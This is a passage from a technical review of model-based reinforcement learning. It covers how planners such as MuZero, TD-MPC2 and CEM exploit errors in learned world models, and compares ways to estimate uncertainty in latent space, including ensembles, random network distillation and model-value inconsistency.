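Suppose every plan is worth 0, and the model's prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The prediction for a randomly chosen plan averages 0. The highest of 5 predictions averages about 1.16, and the highest of 50 about 2.25, but the agent receives 0 whichever plan it chooses.

The errors also make the agent choose worse plans. If one plan is truly worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the agent picks the good plan about 49% of the time with 5 plans and about 13% with 50.

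The effect is stronger when the model's errors are much larger for some plans than for others. Suppose all 50 plans are worth 0 again, but the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for 45 familiar plans and 1 for 5 unfamiliar ones. One of the 5 unfamiliar plans then has the highest predicted value about 93% of the time. MuZero's model is least accurate on action sequences the agent seldom takes, so a search that ignores the policy prior will tend to choose them.

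In practice the errors are correlated, because one network makes all the predictions and many plans share their first steps. An error common to all plans doesn't affect which one is chosen. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.75, the best of 50 plans looks worth about 1.12 instead of 2.25.

### What averaging and depth change

MuZero's search averages the estimates from all simulations that pass through an action. If an action has 16 estimates with independent errors of standard deviation 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the best of five such actions looks worth only about 0.29. But if half the variance is shared by all 16 estimates, the standard deviation of the average falls only to about 0.73.

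Some of this sharing is built into the search. Every estimate for a root action includes the reward predicted for that action, so averaging can't reduce an error in it. The leaf values come from different latent states, so their errors are more likely to cancel. When Guei and colleagues averaged predicted values, the errors largely cancelled in Go but not in Pong. The average also gives more weight to branches that look good, because the search visits them more often. Those visits can correct an overestimated leaf value, unless the value head also overestimates states deeper in the branch.

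Searching deeper replaces part of the value head's estimate with predicted rewards. It hardly shrinks the error in the remaining part, because at MuZero's Atari discount a leaf value five steps down keeps 98.5% of its weight. It also gives the planner more plans to choose from. With four actions, there are 4 one-step plans and 1,024 five-step plans. If all the plans were equally good and their errors were independent with standard deviation 1, the best-looking plan would be overestimated on average by about 1.03 at one step and 3.25 at five. The real increase is smaller because the longer plans share many steps. Deeper search therefore helps only if the predicted rewards are accurate enough to make up for the larger number of plans.

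Schrittwieser and colleagues designed MuZero partly to address this kind of problem. They warn that the errors of a model learned separately from the planner may compound during planning, so they train the model to predict the quantities the search uses. However, this training follows recorded actions, so an overrated plan gets corrected only if the agent carries it out or learns from similar experience. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientTDMPC*, point out that reanalyse, which repeats the search on stored data, weakens this correction. The agent never carries out the actions the repeated search chooses, so no new data can show that the search overrated them.

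### Models that rank policies wrongly

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical definition of model exploitation. It compares two transition models, such as the real environment $\mathcal{T}$ and the agent's model $\mathcal{T}'$, under the same reward function. The two are exploitable if the set of policies under consideration contains a pair, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite orders:

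$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi)$$

Here $J$ is the expected return. The definition isolates errors in the dynamics, because the reward is correct and there is no value head.

In 2022 Skalse and others defined reward hacking with the same two inequalities, but with two reward functions in one environment. Any case of exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking by keeping the real transitions and defining a second reward that scores each state and action according to how much more often $\pi'$ visits it than $\pi$ does. The return of $\pi'$ is then higher than that of $\pi$ under the second reward but lower under the original.

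The reverse doesn't always work. Suppose that, wherever the agent is, the intended reward is 1 for pressing the left button and the second reward is 1 for pressing the right one. The two rewards conflict, but a wrong transition model can't change how any policies rank, because the return doesn't depend on where the agent goes.

The main theorem covers policy sets that contain an *open set*, meaning a policy together with all policies whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly. On such a set, two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof compares how small changes in the action probabilities affect the return in each model. If the direction of fastest improvement differs between the models, some small change raises the return in one and lowers it in the other, so the policies before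 and after that change are a misranked pair. If the direction is the same in both models at every policy in the open set, the models rank all policies identically.

Limiting the agent to good policies doesn't avoid the problem, since the result also holds for the set of all nearly optimal policies. But the theorem shows only that a misranked pair of policies exists. The difference in their returns may be tiny, and a planner may never have to choose between them. A tree search also compares a finite number of action sequences, and for finite sets of policies nobody has found a general condition that guarantees a safe but imperfect model exists. A model that satisfies proper value equivalence exactly for all policies ranks them all correctly, so it isn't exploitable.

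### The safe horizon

A second result allows for small mistakes. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if each favours a different policy by more than $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the model's largest error in next-state probabilities over all states and actions, measured as total variation distance. Exploitation by more than $\varepsilon$ is then impossible if

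$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \ \le\ \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The left side is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. The right side is the *safe horizon*, which is 11 steps when $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$.

A two-state example shows that the formula can't be improved. The agent starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. One action keeps it there, while the other has a 1% chance of sending it to a dead end with no reward. With an effective horizon of 11, always choosing the first action has a value of 11 and always choosing the second has a value of 10. A model that swaps the two actions has an error of only 0.01 in its probabilities, but its value for each policy is off by exactly 1, so it ranks the worse policy first.

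MuZero's Atari discount gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. To rule out exploitation by more than $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta$ would have to be at most about 0.000009. Even if $\varepsilon$ were a tenth of the largest possible return, $\delta$ could be at most about 0.0003.

The formula doesn't apply directly to MuZero, because MuZero's latent states don't correspond one-to-one to real states and MuZero also has to learn the rewards. The theory also assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully. A value-equivalent model can have very inaccurate transitions and still give correct returns, so planning beyond the safe horizon doesn't prove that a model is exploitable.

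### When a longer search finds a worse plan

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often planners exploit errors in three released latent models: DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and JEPA-WM. None is value-equivalent. They have no reward or value head, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted final latent state is close to that of a goal image. The study therefore isolates errors in the dynamics function.

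One planner, the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and samples the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in a simulator after each of 30 rounds. On Wall, a task in which an agent has to get through a door to another room, DINO-WM's plans succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds but 39% after 30. With 60 rounds, success fell to 28%. The predicted cost kept falling while the real cost rose.

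Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. Among the problems that a planner's plan from at least one round solves, the planner's *adversarial rate* is the share that its final plan fails. They tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner, some of which used MPPI, another sampling planner. The rate was between 14% and 68% in seven combinations and at most 8% in the other six.

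They also measured the selection effect directly. With DINO-WM on Wall, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their real costs at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20. By then, most of a plan's predicted advantage over another came from model error.

The adversarial plans were hard to recognise from the model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detection using the predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. Detection using the predicted states scored only 0.63 at best, because the planner had optimised those states to look like success, which made them look normal.

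The remedy, called a *round-trip check*, also uses the planned actions. The models in the study predict one latent state for every five actions. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the sum of the five actions from two successive latent states encoded from real frames. They used the sum because many blocks of five actions lead from one state to the same next state. During planning, the network estimates this sum from the predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions add up to something different. The check added 0.2% to CEM's planning time on Wall and 3.1% on Cube.

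| Model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
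| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |

Where adversarial plans were rare, the check did not significantly improve results and sometimes seemed to hurt them. For example, success fell from 67% to 52% with JEPA-WM on PushT, a block-pushing task.

The high adversarial rates for DINO-WM on Wall come largely from a fault in the training data. The agent in the images moves two units per unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions lowered CEM's adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. Replanning also makes up for many failed plans. On Wall, when the agent could make a second plan and each search stopped after 10 rounds, CEM succeeded on 88% of problems without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, the check raised success from 70% to 81% even with replanning.

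It matters that the small network learned from real frames. In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied similar models and found that a rule can infer actions easily from predicted states but fail on real ones. A network trained on the model's own predictions might learn such a rule and approve a plan that would fail.

Applying the check to MuZero would be difficult. The latent states MuZero predicts needn't resemble the ones it encodes from observations, so a network trained on encoded states could make errors on predicted ones. Two actions with the same effect on future rewards can also lead to the same latent state, in which case no network could identify which action the agent had planned.

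### Overestimated values in TD-MPC2

TD-MPC2 is closer to MuZero because it trains a reward head and a value head on imagined latent states. Evers and colleagues therefore count its family of agents as value-equivalent, although TD-MPC2 also learns to predict its next encoded latent state. To control simulated robots, it uses MPPI to sample 512 three-step action sequences at a time and estimates each sequence's return from the predicted rewards and the predicted value of the last state.

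*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's predicted value at the start of an episode with the average return its policy network earned over 100 episodes. The prediction was 15% too high for a hopping robot with 4 action dimensions and 231% too high for a trotting dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61, it was 746% too high on one task and 2,159% too high on another, or more than 20 times the real return. Such percentages can look extreme when the real return is small. The value head made these predictions from encoded starting observations, without unrolling the model, so the test isolates the value head from the dynamics function and the reward head.

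Lin and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between the policy network and the planner. Training pushes the policy network towards actions with high predicted values, so it tends to select actions whose values are overestimated. But the agent follows the planner, which often selects other actions, so the agent seldom tries the overrated ones and the errors persist. The errors also spread to other states, because the value head's targets include the predicted values of the policy network's actions.

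Planning further ahead doesn't remove the errors. On the humanoid running task, the value error with one-step planning grew almost steadily over two million training steps. With three-step planning, it grew faster at first and then slowed. Lin and colleagues also bound the loss from planning, assuming the rewards are known exactly. With their settings, the bound multiplies the value error by about 1.3 million, so it can't give a realistic estimate of the loss.

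Their remedy trains the policy network to stay close to the actions the planner took. This greatly reduced the overestimation and more than doubled the average score on 13 humanoid tasks. A policy network that only imitated the planner did nearly as well on the two tasks where they tried it. MuZero already trains its policy network to imitate the search, so it should suffer less from this mismatch, and the percentages for TD-MPC2 shouldn't be applied to it. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes three other recent TD-MPC variants that also bring the policy closer to the planner.

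Value heads can also underestimate returns. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that TD-MPC2 underestimated the returns of a stronger agent's policy on a simulated dog-running task, and did so much more when trained without its planner. These results are compatible with Lin and colleagues' findings, because Lin and colleagues tested actions that TD-MPC2's own policy network had learned to choose for their high predicted values, while the stronger agent's actions hadn't been selected that way. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) adds that the value head learns the value of the policy network, which is often weaker than the planner. The value head's estimate can therefore be too high for the policy network and still too low for what the agent will achieve by continuing to plan.

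Evers and colleagues try to make the planner less sensitive to single errors. Their agent estimates each plan's return when the plan is cut off at each depth from one to six steps, then averages the estimates. A plan with estimates of 3, 3 and 9 at three successive depths would average 5 and lose to one with 6, 6 and 6, despite its higher estimate at the last depth. The agent also averages over four dynamics functions. In a separate test on five tasks, adding two, four or eight dynamics functions to an existing agent improved a combined measure of learning speed and performance by 10%, 22% and 33%, which is indirect evidence that the estimates became more accurate. On some tasks, Evers and colleagues' agent also penalises uncertain plans when it reanalyses old data.

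None of these studies separates the reward head's errors from the dynamics function's. One could do this by running a chosen plan in a simulator and encoding the real observations. Suppose the model predicts a total reward of 5 from imagined latent states, the reward head predicts 2 from the encoded ones, and the plan earns 1. Most of the error would then seem to come from the dynamics function. The split would be only approximate because the reward head learns to compensate for some of the dynamics function's errors.

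## Ways to measure uncertainty in latent space and what they respond to

Running a plan in a simulator shows how wrong the model was, but many tasks have no accurate simulator. A cautious planner also needs an uncertainty estimate while it is still comparing plans, so it has to compute one from its own latent states and networks. The several methods for doing this should all give a high number where the agent has little data, but each also responds to other things and misses some cases.

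### Ensembles of latent predictors

One common method trains several networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action, and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions disagree. The networks learn to make similar predictions where data are plentiful, but where data are missing, their predictions depend on their random starting weights and tend to differ.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, used such an ensemble to stop a robot arm from causing accidents such as toppling a Jenga tower. Their world model was a generative one that compresses camera images, not a value-equivalent one. After training it, they fitted $K$ further predictors, each of which outputs a normal distribution $p_j$ over the next latent state. Their estimate of epistemic uncertainty is

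$$u(z,a) = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} p_j\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} H(p_j), \qquad H(p) = -\log \int p(z')^2\, dz'$$

Here $H$ is a type of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the entropy of all the predictions pooled together. The second is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which represents randomness in the environment. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the disagreement between predictors. *Biased Dreams* (2026) uses a related measure, a Jensen-Shannon divergence, to test latent world models.

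Suppose the latent state is a single number and two predictors give means that are 1 apart. Then $u$ is about 0.12 if each prediction has a standard deviation of 1, and about 0.69 if each has a standard deviation of 0.1, because the predictions then barely overlap. The second value is the maximum for two equally wide predictions, so moving them further apart would not raise $u$.

Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't reveal an error when all the networks make the same mistake. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) trained an ensemble of classifiers on points that form two interleaved crescents. The ensemble was uncertain along the boundary between the crescents but confident elsewhere, even far from any data, because its networks were too similar. Networks that predict latent states can also disagree about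 details that don't affect the return.

### Ensembles of reward or value heads

Several reward heads can share one model, with the standard deviation of their predictions as the estimate:

$$\sigma(z,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(r_j(z,a) - \bar r(z,a)\big)^2}$$

Value heads work the same way but take only the latent state as input. If five reward heads predict 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 points for a lever the agent has never pulled, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.1. The standard deviation is in points, so a planner can compare it with the difference in predicted return between two plans.

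In games where rewards are rare, all five heads learn to predict 0 almost everywhere, and they may also predict 0 for the lever. One remedy is to add a different untrained random function to each head. The rest of each head learns to cancel this function where there are data, and elsewhere the functions make the heads' predictions differ. In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero doesn't train its reward head, so only value heads could give a useful spread.

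### Random network distillation and visit counts

*Random network distillation* uses one fixed network $f$ with random weights and trains a second network $\hat f$ to copy its output on the agent's experience. The estimate is the remaining error:

$$u(x) = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The output of $f$ has nothing to do with the task, but the network trained to copy it should be accurate on inputs like those in the training data and inaccurate on others. Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). They trained the copy on mostly zeros and some examples of another digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of those examples grew.

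Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction error can be high: too little data, a random target, a network that can't represent the target, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the first is epistemic uncertainty. Using a fixed, randomly initialized network as the target rules out the second, because the same input always gives the same output. It also rules out the third if the predictor has the same architecture as the target. Their agent, rewarded only for finding high errors, explored more than half the rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which MuZero scored 0.

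That agent's input $x$ was the game's screen, whereas in latent space it would be the latent state. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that the method then measures how familiar the state is, without considering the action. For example, a robot may be familiar with a staircase and with driving at full speed, but never have combined the two. When they replaced the actions in a Dreamer model's imagined futures with random ones, the error was between 0.80 and 1.02 times its usual level on four tasks. With other models, it rose on some tasks.

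Wen and colleagues also opened a sealed door in a maze after training and checked whether the uncertainty estimate was higher in the new room. Distillation on latent states scored between 0.22 and 0.53 across four world models, where 0.5 is chance. The new room had the same kind of walls as the rest of the maze, so it may have looked familiar. None of the four models is value-equivalent. The comparison was also designed to support Wen and colleagues' own method, which scored between 0.77 and 0.96.

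The random target can distort the estimate. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) finds that with a single target network, the error can be uneven across uniformly distributed data, and that using several random targets makes it more uniform.

Visit counts are simpler. If the agent has been in a state $n$ times, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is a common estimate. (These are visits in the environment. The counts $N(z,a)$ in MuZero's search are imagined visits and add no data.) A vector of thousands of numbers almost never repeats exactly, so an agent with large latent states needs a *pseudo-count*, which Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2016. It comes from a model that estimates how common each state is. If the model gives a state probability $\rho$ before training on one more visit to it and $\rho'$ afterwards, the pseudo-count is

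$$\hat n = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

For a simple tally with 2 visits out of 100, $\rho$ is 2/100 and $\rho'$ is 3/101, which gives a count of 2. If the model treats similar states alike, a new state can start with a positive count, so the result depends on which states the model treats as similar. A count also doesn't measure how hard the outcome is to predict. After a hundred visits, the uncertainty measure is 0.1 whether the reward was the same every time or varied widely.

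### Model-value inconsistency

A MuZero-style agent can estimate the value of one state in several ways without any extra networks. It can use the value head directly, or unroll the model for $k$ steps and combine the predicted rewards with the final value, as the tree search does:

$$E_k = r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r^k + \gamma^k v^k$$

Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, treat the estimates $E_0, E_1, \dots, E_n$ as an ensemble. Their signal, *model-value inconsistency*, is the standard deviation of the $n+1$ estimates:

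$$\sigma_n(z^0) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}\big(E_k - \bar E\big)^2}$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the value head predicts 12 for an unfamiliar state. The model predicts a reward of 1 at each step, and the value head predicts 10 for each of the next two latent states. The three estimates of the unfamiliar state's value are 12, 1 + 9 = 10 and 1 + 0.9 + 8.1 = 10, so the inconsistency is about 0.94.

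With a perfect model and the true value function of the agent's policy, the estimates would all be equal when averaged over the policy's actions. A spread in these averages proves that the model, the value head or both are wrong. The cause isn't necessarily a lack of data, because a small network can give inconsistent estimates for states it was trained on thousands of times. In practice, the agent samples actions from its policy, which adds some noise, but Filos and colleagues found only minor differences between using one action sequence and averaging over 100.

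The estimates can differ in unfamiliar states because each combines the networks differently. $E_0$ uses only the value head, while $E_5$ also applies the dynamics function five times, so their errors may differ. Computing $E_n$ produces all the rewards and latent states that the shorter estimates need, so comparing the estimates takes little more computation than one unroll.

Filos and colleagues first tested the inconsistency measure in an empty grid of 25 cells with no rewards. They collected 500 steps of random movement, removed every transition into or out of the top left cell, and fitted a table of transitions, rewards and values. The inconsistency was higher at the unvisited cell than at visited ones. With longer unrolls, it spread to neighbouring cells until the pattern resembled that of an ordinary ensemble of value functions. A policy that sought inconsistency reached the unvisited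 cell more often than random movement did, and about as often as a policy that used the ordinary ensemble. A policy that avoided inconsistency still tended to stay away from the cell when the chance of a random move was raised from 10% to 50%. But each cell had its own entry in the table, so the agent could not confuse the new cell with a familiar one.

The experiment closest to MuZero used Muesli, a DeepMind agent with a deterministic model trained on rewards and values. Filos and colleagues trained it on different numbers of levels in five Procgen video games for 100 million frames, then computed the standard deviation of $E_1$ to $E_5$. This inconsistency was always low on training levels and higher on new ones. Training on more levels reduced the inconsistency on new levels and improved scores there. An ensemble of five value heads showed a similar pattern in a single run.

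These are averages over whole levels, so they don't show that the signal identifies the individual states where a prediction is wrong. Filos and colleagues also added untrained random functions to Muesli's reward and value heads to make predictions vary in unfamiliar states. A standard MuZero has no such functions, so its inconsistency might rise less.

They also used the signal to make Dreamer explore. To make rewards harder to find, they set all rewards below a threshold to zero for a simulated walking robot that normally earns up to 1 point per step. The planners with a bonus took the ensemble's average and added a small multiple of its standard deviation.

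| Agent | All rewards kept | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 1,000 | 720 | 570 | 80 |
| Planning with the average of the $E_k$ | 1,000 | 860 | 690 | 210 |
| The same plus a bonus for inconsistency | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 330 |
| Ensemble of value heads, with bonus | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 280 |
| Ensemble of models, with bonus | 1,000 | 910 | 730 | 210 |

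The signal did at least as well as the ordinary ensembles, although with three runs per agent the differences from the value-head ensemble are within the margin of error. Exploration is also a weaker test of the signal than cautious planning. An exploring agent can benefit from a roughly correct signal, because a false alarm leads only to a wasted visit, whereas a cautious planner can fail if the signal misses a single danger.

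Averaging the estimates also helped on a simplified Breakout, where a Value Prediction Network, one of MuZero's forerunners, scored 22.0 with the average as its training target, 13.8 with $E_1$ alone and 4.2 with $E_5$ alone. On a simplified Freeway, the average did no better than $E_1$.

### When the model and the value head agree and are both wrong

Low inconsistency doesn't prove that a prediction is accurate. Wrong rewards can add up to the right values, as in the looping model, but they can also add up to wrong values. Suppose the value head predicts 500 for an unfamiliar state, and the model predicts a reward of 50 and a return to the same latent state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the one-step estimate is 50 + 450 = 500, and every longer estimate is also 500. The inconsistency is 0, even if the state's true value is 0.

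Filos and colleagues note that training on real rewards prevents such solutions, but it can do this directly only in states where the agent has data. In other states, the model and the value network may still disagree by chance. Such disagreement is less likely in Dreamer, because it trains its value network only on imagined futures, which teaches the network to agree with the model even where the model is wrong.

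At MuZero's discount, the estimates can agree closely and still have large errors, even without a contrived model. Suppose the model is perfect, but the value head overestimates every state on the path by 10 points. With $\gamma = 0.997$, the six estimates are too high by 10, 9.97, 9.94, 9.91, 9.88 and 9.85. Their standard deviation is about 0.05 if the path is deterministic. It doesn't reveal the error because almost all of each estimate comes from the same value head. Lin and colleagues found large overestimates of this general kind in TD-MPC2. An ensemble of value heads might detect them, unless training had biased all the heads in the same direction.

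### Distances without a fixed unit

Suppose the reward head computes $50 z_1 + 0.5 z_2$. If two latent predictors disagree by 0.1 in $z_1$, their predicted rewards differ by 5 points, but if they disagree by 0.1 in $z_2$, the rewards differ by only 0.05, even though the distance in latent space is the same. Storing $z_2$ at a tenth of its size, with the model's functions adjusted to match, would also shrink disagreement in $z_2$ to a tenth without changing any predicted reward or value.

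Seo and colleagues' measure avoids the scaling problem because stretching a latent dimension increases both the gap between predictions and the spread of each prediction. It still measures disagreement relative to predicted randomness, not in points, so it needs a threshold for how much disagreement is too much. Seo and colleagues set this threshold with *conformal prediction*, using recorded runs held back from training. At a chosen level of 95%, for example, at least 95% of familiar transitions should fall below the threshold. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that any particular share of unfamiliar transitions will rise above it.

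Separately trained MuZero agents each develop their own latent coordinates, so the distance between their latent states is meaningless. In an ensemble of such agents, one can compare only their predicted rewards, values and action choices.

### Feature collapse

Heads that share an encoder $h$ also share its errors. If the encoder gives two observations $o$ and $o'$ the same latent state, then for any estimator $u$ that reads only latent states and actions,

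$$u(h(o), a) = u(h(o'), a)$$

Even a thousand reward heads would show exactly the same disagreement for $o$ and $o'$ if the encoder maps both observations to the same latent state. If $o$ is familiar and $o'$ is new, the uncertainty estimate for $o'$ will be as low as for $o$. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this mapping of unfamiliar inputs to the features of familiar ones *feature collapse*.

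Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, describe what an encoder needs in order to avoid it. Its distances should match a meaningful distance $d$ between inputs, within fixed limits:

$$L_1\, d(o,o') \ \le\ \lVert h(o) - h(o') \rVert \ \le\ L_2\, d(o,o')$$

The upper limit stops trivial changes from moving the latent state far. The lower limit, with $L_1$ above zero, stops the encoder from merging inputs that differ meaningfully. An encoder that merges an intact vase with a broken one violates the lower limit, because the distance between the inputs is positive and the distance between their latent states is 0. Liu and colleagues show that ordinary classifiers lack this property too, since their confidence depends on distance from the class boundary, not from the training data.

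Some training objectives encourage collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) identifies one whose loss includes a term that falls as the features of different training points become more alike. MuZero's loss has no such term, but it allows merging, as in the vase example, and a small network can save capacity by merging. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) suggests collapse as a reason that uncertainty measures based on distance or density in feature space had not matched ensembles of separate networks.

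The dynamics function can cause a similar problem. Seo and colleagues trained a model on images of a simple car but left out all runs in which the car entered a danger zone. When the model imagined driving into the zone, the car jumped to a safe place in the next imagined image. The latent state after the jump looked familiar, so an estimator that read only that state would not have flagged the problem. Their ensemble therefore takes the earlier state and the action as inputs, because its predictors can still disagree on those. The planner then has to carry this uncertainty through the rest of the plan. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) presents a tree search that does this.

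### Harmless and harmful merging

Merging two situations isn't always a mistake. In a deterministic environment, let $R_k(o, a_1, \dots, a_k)$ be the reward at step $k$ after starting from observation $o$ and taking those actions. Merging $o$ and $o'$ is harmless for the task if

$$R_k(o, a_1, \dots, a_k) = R_k(o', a_1, \dots, a_k) \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and every action sequence}$$

Merging is harmful if the equation holds for the sequences and situations in the training data but fails elsewhere. The training loss is the same whether or not the merging is harmful.

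Suppose a delivery robot has trained in houses with matt and glossy floors. All the floors were dry and driving fast earned 1 point on either kind, so the encoder learned to ignore gloss. In those houses this is harmless, and it helps the robot apply what it learns on matt floors to glossy ones. Then the robot meets a glossy patch of ice, where driving fast causes a crash and a reward of −10. The encoder maps the ice to the same latent state as a dry floor. Latent predictors and reward heads agree, because they were trained on thousands of examples of driving fast from that state. Distillation on latent states gives a low error, the visit count is high, and the model and the value head are consistent. All the uncertainty estimates are therefore low, although the predicted reward is 11 points too high.

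The robot's uncertainty about the ice is epistemic, because a few drives across it would remove it. But part of this uncertainty concerns which encoder is right, and the estimators take the encoder as given. If several encoders fit the data equally well, the total variance of the predicted reward is

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[\operatorname{Var}(r \mid h)\right] + \operatorname{Var}_h\left(\mathbb{E}[r \mid h]\right)$$

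An ensemble of reward heads on one encoder estimates only the variance inside the first term, for that encoder. Suppose the heads on an encoder that discards gloss predict 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the heads on an encoder that retains gloss predict −3 with the same standard deviation. If both encoders are equally plausible, the total standard deviation is about 2, or 20 times the standard deviation within either set of heads. Training several encoders could therefore help, but they all minimise the same loss and may all discard gloss.

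An estimator that reads the camera image directly could respond to the ice if it looks different enough from a glossy floor, but it would also respond to irrelevant changes such as new wallpaper. Filos and colleagues see an advantage in their signal because it measures ignorance about rewards and values, and so should not react to irrelevant details.

van Amersfoort and colleagues show that the training data can't settle which details are irrelevant. In their example, the correct label depends only on the sign of one number, $x_1$, and a second number, $x_2$, usually lies within a few units of 0. A new input then arrives with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1{,}000$. If the numbers are medical measurements, the model should probably raise an alarm. If $x_2$ is the temperature on a distant planet, the model is right to ignore it. The data are identical in the two cases, so a designer has to supply the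 answer or the agent has to collect more data.

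## Tests of whether latent uncertainty tracks real error

To test an uncertainty estimate, researchers have a model predict the outcome of a sequence of actions, carry out the same actions in a simulator, and check whether the estimate was high where the prediction was wrong. In some recent tests, the estimate was generally higher for larger errors, but in others it fell as the error grew. Almost all of these tests used models that learn to reconstruct images or to predict their own latent states, so it's unclear how far the results apply to MuZero.

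### Dreamer models over 50 imagined steps

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained Dreamer-type models on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. They did five training runs per task and repeated the experiment with a version of the model that represents part of its latent state with categories instead of continuous numbers. For each model, they also trained five separate predictors of the next latent state and used the disagreement among them as the uncertainty estimate.

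To measure real error, the researchers added a decoder that reads the robot's body positions from the latent state. Adding it barely changed how well the agents performed. For each run, the researchers took the 10 starting states with the lowest disagreement and the 10 with the highest. From each state, they let the agent's policy act for 50 steps inside the model, then replayed the same actions in the simulator. The error at each step was the average distance between the decoded positions and the simulated ones.

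Disagreement was low throughout for the familiar starts. For the unfamiliar ones, it began high but soon fell to the same level. The real error kept growing in both cases, so by the later steps disagreement did not indicate that the predictions were wrong.

The predicted rewards were also systematically too high. But they were accurate when the model received a real observation before each one-step prediction. The reward head therefore seems to work on latent states close to encoded ones, and most of the overestimate probably comes from the dynamics function, which produces latent states that don't match what happens in the simulator.

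The design exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starts for their high disagreement, so the estimate had to begin high. Some of its later fall would be expected of any noisy quantity selected when it was high. Replaying actions can also magnify small errors. If the simulated hopper lands slightly earlier than the imagined one, its next push comes at the wrong moment and it may fall over, even if the model is accurate at every step. An agent that observes the world again after each action could correct for this.

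### The proposed attractor

Berger and colleagues suggest that imagined rollouts drift towards regions of latent space that the training data cover well. They projected the latent states onto two dimensions and plotted the direction in which the model usually moves from each region. A rollout from an unfamiliar start joined the main flow of familiar trajectories, where the five predictors agree. On a similar cheetah task, a model that predicts the robot's physical state directly became unstable from an unfamiliar start, and its disagreement stayed high.

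The drift could also explain the inflated rewards. The policy has learned to run well, so the robot is running well in most of the best-covered states. When a rollout starts with a stumble and drifts into those states, the model predicts the rewards of a good run.

The researchers describe this analysis as qualitative and its results as observations, not definitive findings. They plotted only the lowest- and highest-uncertainty rollouts from the best training run for each task. Paths that look close together in the two-dimensional plots can also be far apart in the full latent space. The researchers suspect that the problem comes from how Dreamer learns its latent space, in which case a better uncertainty estimate wouldn't be enough to fix it.

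In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), Donna Vakalis looked for similar behaviour in joint-embedding models. The models' imagined futures moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories, but the full set of signs that Vakalis had specified in advance as evidence of an attractor did not appear.

### One step against many

Disagreement can stop tracking the total error even without an attractor. Suppose a robot slides on an unfamiliar patch of ice, and the model's prediction of its position is off by 1 metre. The predictors disagree about that step. The next 49 steps are on ordinary floor, and the model predicts each movement correctly but starts from the wrong position. Disagreement is now close to zero, but the predicted position is still off by 1 metre.

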